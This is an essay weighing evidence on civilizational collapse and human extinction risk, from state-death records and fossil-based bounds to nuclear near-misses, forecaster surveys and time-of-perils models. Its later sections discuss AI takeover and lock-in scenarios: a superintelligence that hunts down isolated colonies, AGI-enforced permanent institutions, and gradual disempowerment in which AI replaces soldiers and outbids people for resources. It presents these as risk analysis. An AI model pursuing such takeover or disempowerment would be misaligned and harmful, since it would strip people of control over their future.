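In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that a modern collapse would be global and worse than any before. He compares civilization to a ladder whose rungs break off as people climb, so a fall becomes more dangerous the higher they go. His "Goliaths" are large societies in which a few people dominate the rest. According to The Irish Times' review of the book, Kemp believes inequality eventually weakens all of them, as elites compete for status and capture the state, until disillusioned citizens fail to unite against a drought, disease or invasion.

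Kemp had explained this danger in the Aeon essay. Unlike premodern farmers, who often lost little when a state fell, people in industrial societies depend on the state's infrastructure, and few could live off the land. Weapons have also become more dangerous. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up.

The essay illustrates dependence by contrasting the 1977 blackout in New York, when police arrested 4,500 looters, with 1877, when losing electricity would have made little difference to most residents. But a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in North America, including New Yorkers, with little looting, and Kemp acknowledges that the city's economic troubles contributed to the disorder in 1977. Dependence on electricity makes a blackout serious, but how people respond also depends on many other conditions.

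The Soviet breakup supports Kemp's view more than it first appears to. No one used a nuclear weapon, partly because the United States paid to secure and dismantle many of the Soviet ones. That help required a rich and stable government outside the collapse, and there would be none if every government failed together.

Kemp also speculates that a plague like the Black Death would make modern society collapse. The Black Death killed about 40 percent of Europeans in four years, yet most kingdoms survived, partly because most people already grew their own food. But the comparison assumes an equally deadly plague. Medieval doctors did not know what caused the disease, whereas modern ones can treat plague with antibiotics and develop vaccines against new viruses, so modern society may be less likely to lose 40 percent of its people, even if it may also be less able to survive such a loss.

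The Irish Times calls the book "exceptionally powerful" but finds it overconfident and vague about its proposed solutions, which include more citizens' assemblies and the abolition of nuclear weapons. The claim about inequality deserves particular caution because almost every large premodern state was unequal, so a list of states that ended cannot show whether more equal ones would have lasted longer. The argument that a global collapse would be worse rests instead on dependence, weapons and the absence of outside help, which would matter whatever caused the collapse.

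### A safer record for individual states

The most common way for a state to end in earlier centuries has become rare since 1945. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that few have disappeared since the Second World War. Her count gives roughly one disappearance every three years between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as today. At that rate, about 27 more would have disappeared by now, even without adjusting for the larger number of states. Far fewer have, so chance is very unlikely to explain the decline.

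Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States has supported. Like the other global links, this norm creates a shared risk, because many small states rely on the same powerful countries and expectations to deter their neighbors. If that support failed, they would all become more vulnerable at once. Russia's invasion of Ukraine challenged the norm.

The norm also gives less protection against collapse from within. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, and Somalia lost its central government in 1991. Most people in these countries survived, and other governments continued to trade and send aid. A lower rate of conquest is therefore good evidence that individual states are safer from their neighbors, but weak evidence of what would happen if many governments failed at once.

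Economies have become steadier. The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and John Wallis (2025) found that countries became rich mainly by shrinking less often and less severely, rather than by growing faster in good years. This conflicts with the simple view that societies become more fragile as they grow more complex. But recessions can become less common in each country and still hit more countries at once, and those of 2009 and 2020 affected most of the world at the same time.

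Stocks, aid and trade make the present system better able to recover than the Bronze Age kingdoms were. How much they help depends on how long a shock lasts and how many places it hits. Food stocks seldom last more than a year, while the simulated nuclear winter is worst in its third year. Aid and trade can help only if some places still have a surplus.

### What one global system can show

About 80 years of records from up to 200 countries provide more than 10,000 country-years of data, enough to show that conquest has become rare. But there is only one global system, so the same period provides only about 80 years of data on its survival. If the present system began in 1945, its survival so far sets an upper limit of about 3.7 percent a year on the hazard, an even looser limit than the one from 250 years of industrial civilization.

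The system changed even within those 80 years. Reliance on imported food almost doubled between 1986 and 2022, so the system that survived the oil shocks of the 1970s was different from the one that faced COVID-19. Moderate shocks can still reveal weak points, as the war in Ukraine did for grain, and governments can test how long a hospital or port would run without its usual supplies. But a system that survives many small shocks may fail after a large one, as the interdependent networks do in the model.

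Interconnection has probably lowered the rate at which individual states end and increased the share of risk they face together. The record since 1945 is too short to show how large that shared risk is. The chance of seeing no global collapse in that time would be 99 percent if the risk were 1 percent per century, and still 92 percent if it were 10 percent per century.

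## What humanity's survival so far shows about extinction

We cannot estimate the chance of human extinction from lists of collapsed states, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Extrapolating from past collapses does not work either, because coups and lost wars are not small versions of an event that kills everyone. Some researchers have therefore looked at how long humanity has already lasted.

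### A limit on natural risk

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use that record to set upper limits on the yearly risk of extinction. They assume a constant hazard, as in the survival curves for states, so the chance of surviving t years at a yearly risk μ is exp(−μt). A risk that would have made our survival very improbable is a poor explanation of it. At a yearly risk of 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a 10 percent chance of surviving this long. At about 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million, and the researchers treat that risk as almost certainly too high. Both limits are lower if the record starts earlier.

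| Record begins with | Years | Risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving | Risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest clearly modern fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

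The 10 percent is the chance of surviving if the risk is 1 in 87,000. The chance that the true risk is higher than that is a different quantity, because it also depends on what one believed beforehand. The last row needs extra caution because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. It gives an upper limit on the risk that the whole genus would end, which could be lower than the risk to any one species.

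Fossils of other species lead to similar estimates. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. Human species and their close relatives lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. By one count, there were 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

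By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material happen about every 17,000 years. That is more often than the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, but such eruptions need not threaten the species. The largest of the past two million years was at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. Researchers once thought it had nearly wiped humans out, but archaeologists have since found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

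Even the limit of 1 in 87,000 is about 300 times lower than the rate at which Ciliberti's empires ended. In the ball-and-ridge picture, the valley's rim was very high compared with any natural disturbance.

### The anthropic shadow

People can study their past only if their ancestors survived it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance of a huge eruption in some past period, and humans had a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Then 50 percent of possible histories have no eruption, 5 percent have an eruption with survivors, and 45 percent have an eruption with no survivors. People exist afterward in 55 percent of histories, and one in eleven of those includes an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times as high as it looks to them. If such an eruption always killed everyone,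 nobody would ever find one in their past, however likely it had been.

The anthropic shadow mainly affects estimates of how often disasters happen that are based on traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. Observations of other galaxies are much less affected, since a supernova there could not have killed our ancestors. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) avoids the problem by using the ages of planets. If some cosmic event often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, Tegmark and Bostrom infer that such events strike a given region less than about once in a billion years.

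Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far the anthropic shadow could distort their limit on the yearly chance of extinction. They assumed that humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limit loosens from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because, if the yearly risk were high, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so quickly, and so would have a shorter past than ours.

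Humanity's survival so far would be no evidence about extinction risk only if science always took about 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the pace of development evidently varied a great deal.

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks that no correction is needed at all. Suppose that k eruptions occurred in n past periods and people survived each with probability q. If the true chance of an eruption is p per period, the probability of this record is

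C × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

where C is the number of possible orders. The last factor is the same for every value of p, so it cannot favor one value over another. The best estimate of p is k/n, exactly as it would be for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses.

The factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors should expect to find if they already know p, but we know what happened and are trying to estimate p. Our survival is itself evidence that eruptions were rare, and leaving this evidence out makes the record seem to understate the danger. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would have existed whatever happened here. She would treat our long survival as evidence of low risk, and we have essentially the same evidence.

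This reply assumes that ordinary reasoning about chances applies even when the outcome affects how many people exist, which philosophers and statisticians dispute. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose that a person should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers who exist. Under their rule, our existence shows little more than that observers were likely to arise somewhere. Applied to extinction, the rule would bring back part of the anthropic shadow, because with enough planets a few species would survive long enough to develop science however high the risk was. But if the risk were high, most of those species would have short histories, so a long history would still be evidence against a high risk.

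The limit on natural risk therefore holds to within a factor of about two on either view, unless science needs a nearly fixed time to develop. The fossil record of other mammals separately supports this limit, because human existence did not depend on the survival of any particular one of those species.

The doomsday argument, which Leslie relied on, gives a much gloomier result from even less information. It treats a person's place in the order of all human births as random, which makes it unlikely that we are among the very first. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to conclude that the risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2 percent a year. A simpler version by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott treats the present as a random moment in humanity's lifespan. Roman reports that it gives 95 percent confidence that the species will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more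 years. He considers both versions uninformative, partly because they assume that nothing is special about the present. Brewer and colleagues accept the reasoning but find that it is only weak evidence against a very large future population.

### Dangers our ancestors did not face

We can't use a low natural risk of extinction to estimate the risk from a new cause. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* gives an example from other species. At the natural rate of the past two million years, about nine of the 29,400 vertebrate species it examined would have gone extinct between 1900 and 2050. Around 543 vertebrate species have already disappeared since 1900, mostly because of people.

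Humans have had nuclear weapons since 1945. If we apply the formula above to 80 years instead of 200,000, an extinction risk of 2.9 percent a year leaves a 10 percent chance of surviving. This upper limit is 2,500 times higher than the one for 200,000 years, and it would allow extinction within a few decades.

Modern conditions may also make natural events more dangerous. A country might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, and a disease that once would have died out in one valley can now spread by air travel. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the possible causes, cites Seth Baum's objection that the natural limit omits such interactions. The limit can still be a useful starting point. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 has to explain how modern life made disease at least 14 times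 as dangerous, even by the loosest limit in the table.

### Nuclear near-misses

Great powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, but they have come close. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By one crew member's account, the submarine's captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of using it.

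False alarms caused other scares. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced similar warnings. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction without knowing that he was right. In 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin.

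These incidents are the most direct evidence about the risk of nuclear war, but turning them into a number requires a guess at how close each one came. President John F. Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even." If the chance was one in three that year and one in 50 in each of the four false alarms, the chance of avoiding war through all five was

(2/3) × 0.98⁴ ≈ 61 percent

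which corresponds to a risk of about 0.6 percent a year over 80 years. If the chance was one in 20 in 1962 and one in 500 in each false alarm, the risk was only about 0.07 percent a year. The second set of guesses is not absurd. In every false alarm, somebody checked the warning against other information before anyone launched a missile, as the procedures intended. On the other hand, governments may have kept other incidents secret.

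An estimate can also start from the years without a war. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, says that if an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

In about 80 years there has been no nuclear war between great powers, so s is 0 and n is about 80, which gives 1/82, or 1.2 percent a year. The rule assumes that before the first trial, every possible chance from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. That assumption is pessimistic because it implies a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in the first year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 100 percent, and yields about 0.6 percent a year. With only 80 years of data, the estimate still depends heavily on the starting assumption.

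By Laplace's rule, the chance of a nuclear war in the next century is about 55 percent. A constant risk of 1.2 percent a year would make it 71 percent, but under the rule the estimated annual risk falls with each year that passes without a nuclear war.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how long a technological civilization lasts. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020), a paper on contact with other intelligent life, starts from a single case, our own, which has not ended. In its model, the most likely average lifespan is twice our civilization's current age. But the expected value is about a third of the maximum the researcher allows, so it depends mostly on that choice.

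### From nuclear war to extinction

The 1.2 percent estimate from Laplace's rule is the chance of a nuclear war, and most such wars would probably leave survivors. If one did cause extinction, it would most likely be through a nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one study that estimates more than five billion deaths after a war between the United States and Russia, and another team that expects much less soot and milder effects. They consider it unlikely that a nuclear war would directly cause extinction. Rodriguez thought the same of most global collapses.

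If the chance of nuclear war is 1.2 percent a year, and one such war in 1,000 would kill everyone, the risk of extinction from nuclear war is about 1 in 82,000 a year. This is close to the upper limit for natural causes, 1 in 87,000. If one war in 100 would kill everyone, the risk would be ten times as high. Nobody has the evidence to determine which of these figures is more accurate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combine Kennedy's odds of war with a one-in-1,000 chance that the war would cause extinction. The resulting risk for 1962 is more than four times even their loosest limit on natural risk. But 1962 was an exceptional year. Averaged over 80 years, a one-in-three chance of war and a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction give a risk of about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below the limit of 1 in 87,000. The example shows that human-made risk can briefly exceed natural risk, but the case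 that it does so on average depends more on technologies newer than nuclear weapons.

The anthropic shadow hardly affects the nuclear record, whichever side is right about it. If humanity would survive 999 of every 1,000 nuclear wars, someone would almost always be left to know that one had happened.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Most estimates of the total risk are personal judgments because there is so little evidence. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-author of the study of natural risk, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. A 2008 survey of people who study global catastrophes produced an estimate of a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100.

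The most detailed comparison between groups comes from a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament brought together experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table shows each group's median forecast for extinction by 2100 next to Ord's figures, which also include other existential catastrophes and cover a full century.

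| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.01% | 1% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 17% |

The participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading one another, yet the two groups' estimates stayed far apart. One likely reason is that people who think a danger is serious are more likely to become experts on it. The groups may also start from different evidence. Starting from how rarely anything kills a whole species leads to a lower estimate than starting from what a new technology might do.

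In a comment on the forum post *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive reports that superforecasters and experts, despite their other disagreements, have been fairly close on how AI affects biological and cyber risks.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction. *is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, another forum post, argues that forecasters get no useful feedback on such questions and that small changes in wording produce very different answers. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, for example, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad, depending on how the question was worded.

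According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that year. This is a good reason to distrust their forecasts of how capable AI will become, but a weaker reason to distrust their forecasts of extinction, because they could have been wrong about the pace of progress and still right that very capable systems would be unlikely to kill everyone. All the tournament forecasts predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

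The superforecasters' total works out to about 0.013 percent a year if spread evenly over the period it covers. On the same basis, the experts' total is about 0.08 percent a year and Ord's is about 0.18 percent. Even the lowest is about 11 times the natural limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. The 0.1 percent used earlier to illustrate the two exits lies between the experts' figure and Ord's.

Humanity's survival since 1945 does little to show which estimate is best. The chance of surviving 80 years is 99 percent at the superforecasters' rate and 86 percent at Ord's, so the record favors the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only about 1.15. Even this factor is too high, because much of the risk in each estimate comes from AI systems that did not exist for most of those years.

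## Whether AI would lead to a lasting safe condition

If the chance of an existential catastrophe stayed at Ord's figure of one in six per century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries. Ord thinks humanity could last far longer because he believes the danger will fall to a very low level if we get through the current period. This view is named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that some planetary civilizations limit their new powers and "safely pass through the time of perils," while others perish.

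Calling the present condition metastable similarly assumes that a more stable one is possible, but civilization may instead move into another condition that is also only metastable. Advanced AI is the hardest case to judge because it might end the other dangers but is also the largest danger in Ord's estimates.

### What a lasting fall in risk would change

The philosopher David Thorstad works out how much depends on this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. His simple model gives every century the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries in a row is (1 − r)ⁱ, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of centuries that humanity survives:

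(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

A risk of 20 percent gives four centuries, and a risk of 0.1 percent gives 999.

In this model, halving the risk of extinction in the current century, without changing the risk in later ones, adds half a century to the expected future, however high the risk is. If r is 20 percent, the chance of surviving the century rises by 10 points. Surviving adds five centuries on average, this one and four more, so the expected gain is half a century. If r is 2 percent, the chance rises by only 1 point, but surviving adds 50 centuries on average, so the gain is the same. Halving a higher risk raises the chance of survival more, but the expected future is shorter by the same factor.

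The result changes if the risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. The expected number of centuries becomes

(1 − (1 − r)ᴺ) × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × (1 − s)/s

where (1 − r)ᴺ is the chance of getting through the dangerous period. With r at 20 percent, the formula gives:

| Length of dangerous period | Chance of getting through | Expected centuries if later risk is 1% per century | If 0.1% | If 0.01% |
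|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 65 | 641 | 6,401 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 14 | 111 | 1,077 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A long future therefore requires both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterward. If the period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds about 16 centuries on average, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model.

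Keeping the risk low enough for long enough would be very difficult. For even odds of lasting another billion years, humanity would need a risk of about 1 in 14 million per century. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) describes this as a coordination problem between generations. Each generation would have to make sacrifices that mostly benefit later ones, and none could punish its successors for failing to do the same. If humanity aimed for an average risk of one in a million per century, a single century with a 10 percent risk would use up the risk allowed for 100,000 centuries.

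### Wisdom, wealth and space

Sagan and Ord both argue that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may mature, and hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how such growth could reduce the risk by so much or so soon. He points out that two countries already each contain more than 15 percent of the world's people. A government of the whole world would protect at most 20 times as many people as the government of a country with only 5 percent.

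That calculation underestimates how much unity could reduce risk. A single world state would have no rival to fight in a nuclear war or to race to build a new weapon, so unity might reduce those risks by much more than a factor of 20. The objection is stronger on timing, since nobody has shown how the world could unite within a century or two.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic argument instead. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In his model,

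risk = δ × Cᵋ/Hᵝ

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and the other letters are constants. Suppose that ε and β are both 1 and that safety output grows two percentage points a year faster than consumption. The risk then falls by about 2 percent a year. If it starts at 0.2 percent a year, the hazards add up to about 0.1 over all time, and humanity has about a 90 percent chance of never succumbing to them.

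Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. Engineered diseases and misaligned AI come from new technology, and safety measures need new technology too. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one toward it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, but each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

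Settling other planets would protect humanity from disasters confined to one of them. Ćirković calls it the only viable prospect for long-term survival, and Elon Musk cites survival as a main reason to colonize Mars. Thorstad accepts that settlement would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but these account for very little of the total risk. Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. In the simple model, eliminating natural risk would lengthen humanity's expected future by about four months.

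Human-made dangers could follow the settlers. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that takes over the Earth but cannot defeat a few Martian colonists. Colonies around other stars would be safer, because a threat limited by the speed of light would take years to reach them. But spreading that far would be slow. Thorstad allows 1,000 years for each colony to mature and send settlers to the next star, about five light-years away, and considers this optimistic. At that pace, people would take 10,000 years to spread 50 light-years. At a risk of 20 percent per century, they would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving the first 5,000 years.

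*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humanity, like other species, is more likely to survive if it is widely distributed. The argument is convincing for settlements that can support themselves and cut off contact with the rest. An isolated colony could escape a pandemic or war that reached most others, but it might not escape an AI system that was looking for it.

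Space settlement could also create new dangers. According to a critical review in The Space Review, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* that it belongs in the same category as nuclear war. He reasons from how states compete for territory and concludes that people should not settle space for at least several centuries, if ever. If he is right, settlement would prolong the dangerous period instead of ending it.

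### AI as a guardian

The remaining argument for lasting safety relies on AI. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) rejects only the arguments that do not appeal to AI, and *High risk, low reward* leaves the AI argument aside as too complicated for a single paper. Bostrom had given planning by a superintelligence as one reason to expect extinction risk to fall. In the strongest form of the argument, a superintelligence would run or advise a single world authority, recognize dangerous technologies early and enforce limits on them everywhere.

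*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum reply to Thorstad, adds that the danger of nuclear war recurs for as long as the weapons exist, whereas superintelligence is a one-time risk. On this view, if superintelligence is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, it will not kill everyone later.

People are unlikely to stop after building one superintelligent system. Each more capable successor could be a new test of alignment, unless the first system prevents others from being built or people find an alignment method that works for all of them.

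The other dangers would also remain if humanity survived the arrival of superintelligence. Ord's total risk of about one in six includes a risk of about one in ten from AI. Without the AI risk, about 1 in 15 per century would remain, which raises the expected future from five centuries to 14. AI would have to reduce the other risks too for the expected future to reach thousands of centuries.

*Charting the precipice*, a forum post, sets out four premises of this argument: aligned AI could solve the remaining existential risks, risk is high now, the future is worth having, and the correct moral theory gives great weight to future lives. Since all four are controversial, the post suggests that a low probability for the whole argument seems reasonable.

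Even a low probability of lasting safety greatly raises the expected length of humanity's future. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, with a 5 percent chance that it will fall to 0.01 percent after two centuries and a 95 percent chance that it will never fall. The expected future is then about 324 centuries, but humanity still has roughly even odds of dying out within a little over three. The average may matter to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, but it would be a very misleading forecast of how long humanity will survive.

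In a forum comment, Thorstad questions whether AI would improve itself fast enough to produce the sudden leap that some writers expect. Growth has to keep accelerating for a long time to produce such a leap. Otherwise it resembles the growth of the world's population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a break with everything before. The guardian argument doesn't require a sudden leap, because AI that became capable enough over several decades could manage the same dangers, provided humanity survived that long.

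### AI and the other dangers

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligent AI could reduce most other existential risks, including those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom. Such an AI could, for instance, design vaccines and detect new diseases sooner.

The same abilities could help an attacker design the disease. Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist who has written about superintelligence, thinks this is true of science in general, because deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. If AI speeds up research, it brings forward dangerous inventions along with protective ones. Suppose 20 dangerous technologies remain to be invented, each with a 5 percent chance of destroying civilization. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent,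 whether they arrive over a thousand years or over twenty. AI improves these odds only if it makes each invention less dangerous or prevents some of them. Cutting each chance to 1 percent would raise the odds of survival to 82 percent.

AI might also make conflict more likely before it can protect anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the greatest disruptions may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself. The paper compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. By the same logic, a government that expected AI to give a rival permanent dominance might attack first, even if that expectation was wrong. Such a war would occur during the dangerous period, and a superintelligence that arrived afterward could not undo it.

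AI therefore lowers the total risk only if defensive uses spread before the most dangerous offensive ones and governments avoid fighting over AI in the meantime. The historical record is little help in judging whether either will happen, because no earlier technology could have taken over the work of preventing catastrophes.

### Institutions that do not age

A permanent institution could solve Thorstad's coordination problem by holding every later generation to the same low level of risk. No past government could have done this, because leaders died, successors disagreed and soldiers refused orders. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work that people can, would remove these causes of change. An institution could store a detailed record of its founders' values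 and use AI systems to interpret and enforce them. The systems would not die of old age, and their operators could copy them, test them and restore an earlier version if their goals began to drift.

Digital copies make accidental change very unlikely. Suppose an institution keeps seven copies of its founding values, random damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting each copy in a given year, and computers compare the copies annually and repair them by majority vote. The vote can fail only if at least four copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 35 × (1/1,000)⁴, or 1 in 29 billion a year.

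Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers supported such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of ending of about 1 in 1.4 million, roughly 5,000 times lower than the rate at which Ciliberti's empires ended. Their argument that this is technically possible is strong for the threats that ended past states, such as succession disputes and mutinies, but weaker for a flaw that every copy of the AI shares. If the AI systems all misread the founders' instructions in the same way, a majority vote among them would preserve the mistake.

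The methods that could preserve a ban on biological weapons do not require good values, and could equally preserve slavery or one family's rule. In the ball-and-ridge picture, a deeper hollow is harder to leave but not necessarily better. A permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, but Thorstad's models cannot show this danger because they treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction, so a secure tyranny would count as a success.

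Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*, lists several developments that could have extremely lasting effects, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. Its author thinks such developments are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, but is not very confident that they will happen.

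Safety may conflict with the freedom to correct mistakes. If people can reform an institution, a reckless generation can weaken it, and giving the institution enough power to stop every such generation would also let it stop reformers. Thorstad asks whether it would be ethical to bind future people to an agreement they had no say in. An institution that controlled only a few dangerous technologies would reduce the conflict, but it would still need enough power to overrule any government that wanted those technologies.

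### Losing influence without a sudden break

People might lose the ability to shape their future even if nobody planned a permanent order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. Workers spend their wages on what they want, so production follows their wishes. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators must keep some of the population cooperative. If AI did most of this work more cheaply, economies and governments would no longer need people.

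The researchers compare the result to states that live on oil revenue. Such a state can neglect its citizens' productivity and political demands because its income comes from elsewhere. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position, and AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not, so the change could happen without any AI system seeking power.

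A remedy in one area could weaken people's position in another. If the government used money from AI companies to support unemployed citizens, this would protect their incomes but make them dependent on the government, which would no longer depend on them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich but decide very little. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities, and extinction becomes possible.

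Kulveit and colleagues note that past systems, however cruel, relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. The high turnover of past governments was therefore partly a safeguard for humanity, and AI could remove it. A society could then gradually enter a lasting condition in which people's basic needs go unmet, without crossing a barrier or having a collapse as a warning.

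Jedlička also discusses a different scenario, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI slowly weakens society's resilience through manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and security threats, until a series of shocks causes an irreversible collapse. This is much closer to metastability, because the barrier erodes first and a disturbance then carries society over it.

Jedlička objects that both accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out how societies notice what is happening to them and organize, protest and fight. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual disempowerment* asks more concretely how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why politicians could not win elections by promising to feed people instead of serving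 AI.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence voters and governments, and that a country that declined to adopt AI might fall behind one that did. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but not why it would always fail. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed, and he expects that it could involve serious conflict.

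AI might help people resist losing influence. If everyone had a system that reliably served their interests, they could ask it which policies would leave them powerless. But companies and governments build and run most AI systems, and a system that faithfully served its owner could still speed up everyone else's loss of influence.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes and tax revolts are effective while the economy still needs workers, so people can resist most effectively when the harm is smallest and easiest to ignore. Labor's share of income would be a better sign of the problem than output, because the economy could grow quickly while people lost control of it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labor's share has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would show that the economy had begun to need people less. Such a fall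 would not show whether people had also lost political influence, which has no comparable measure.

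## What the record implies for the pace of AI development

The pace of AI development matters if AI could either end the other dangers or cause the worst catastrophe of all. The view that the present condition cannot last seems to favor speed, because war, engineered disease or collapse might happen before there is a superintelligence to guard against them. Delay therefore adds to these risks even if it makes AI safer, though the historical record suggests that the risk added each year is small.

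### Who argues for haste

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, where a person who declines to play is safe. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people will keep dying every day, and he expects the existential risk from other new technologies to grow.

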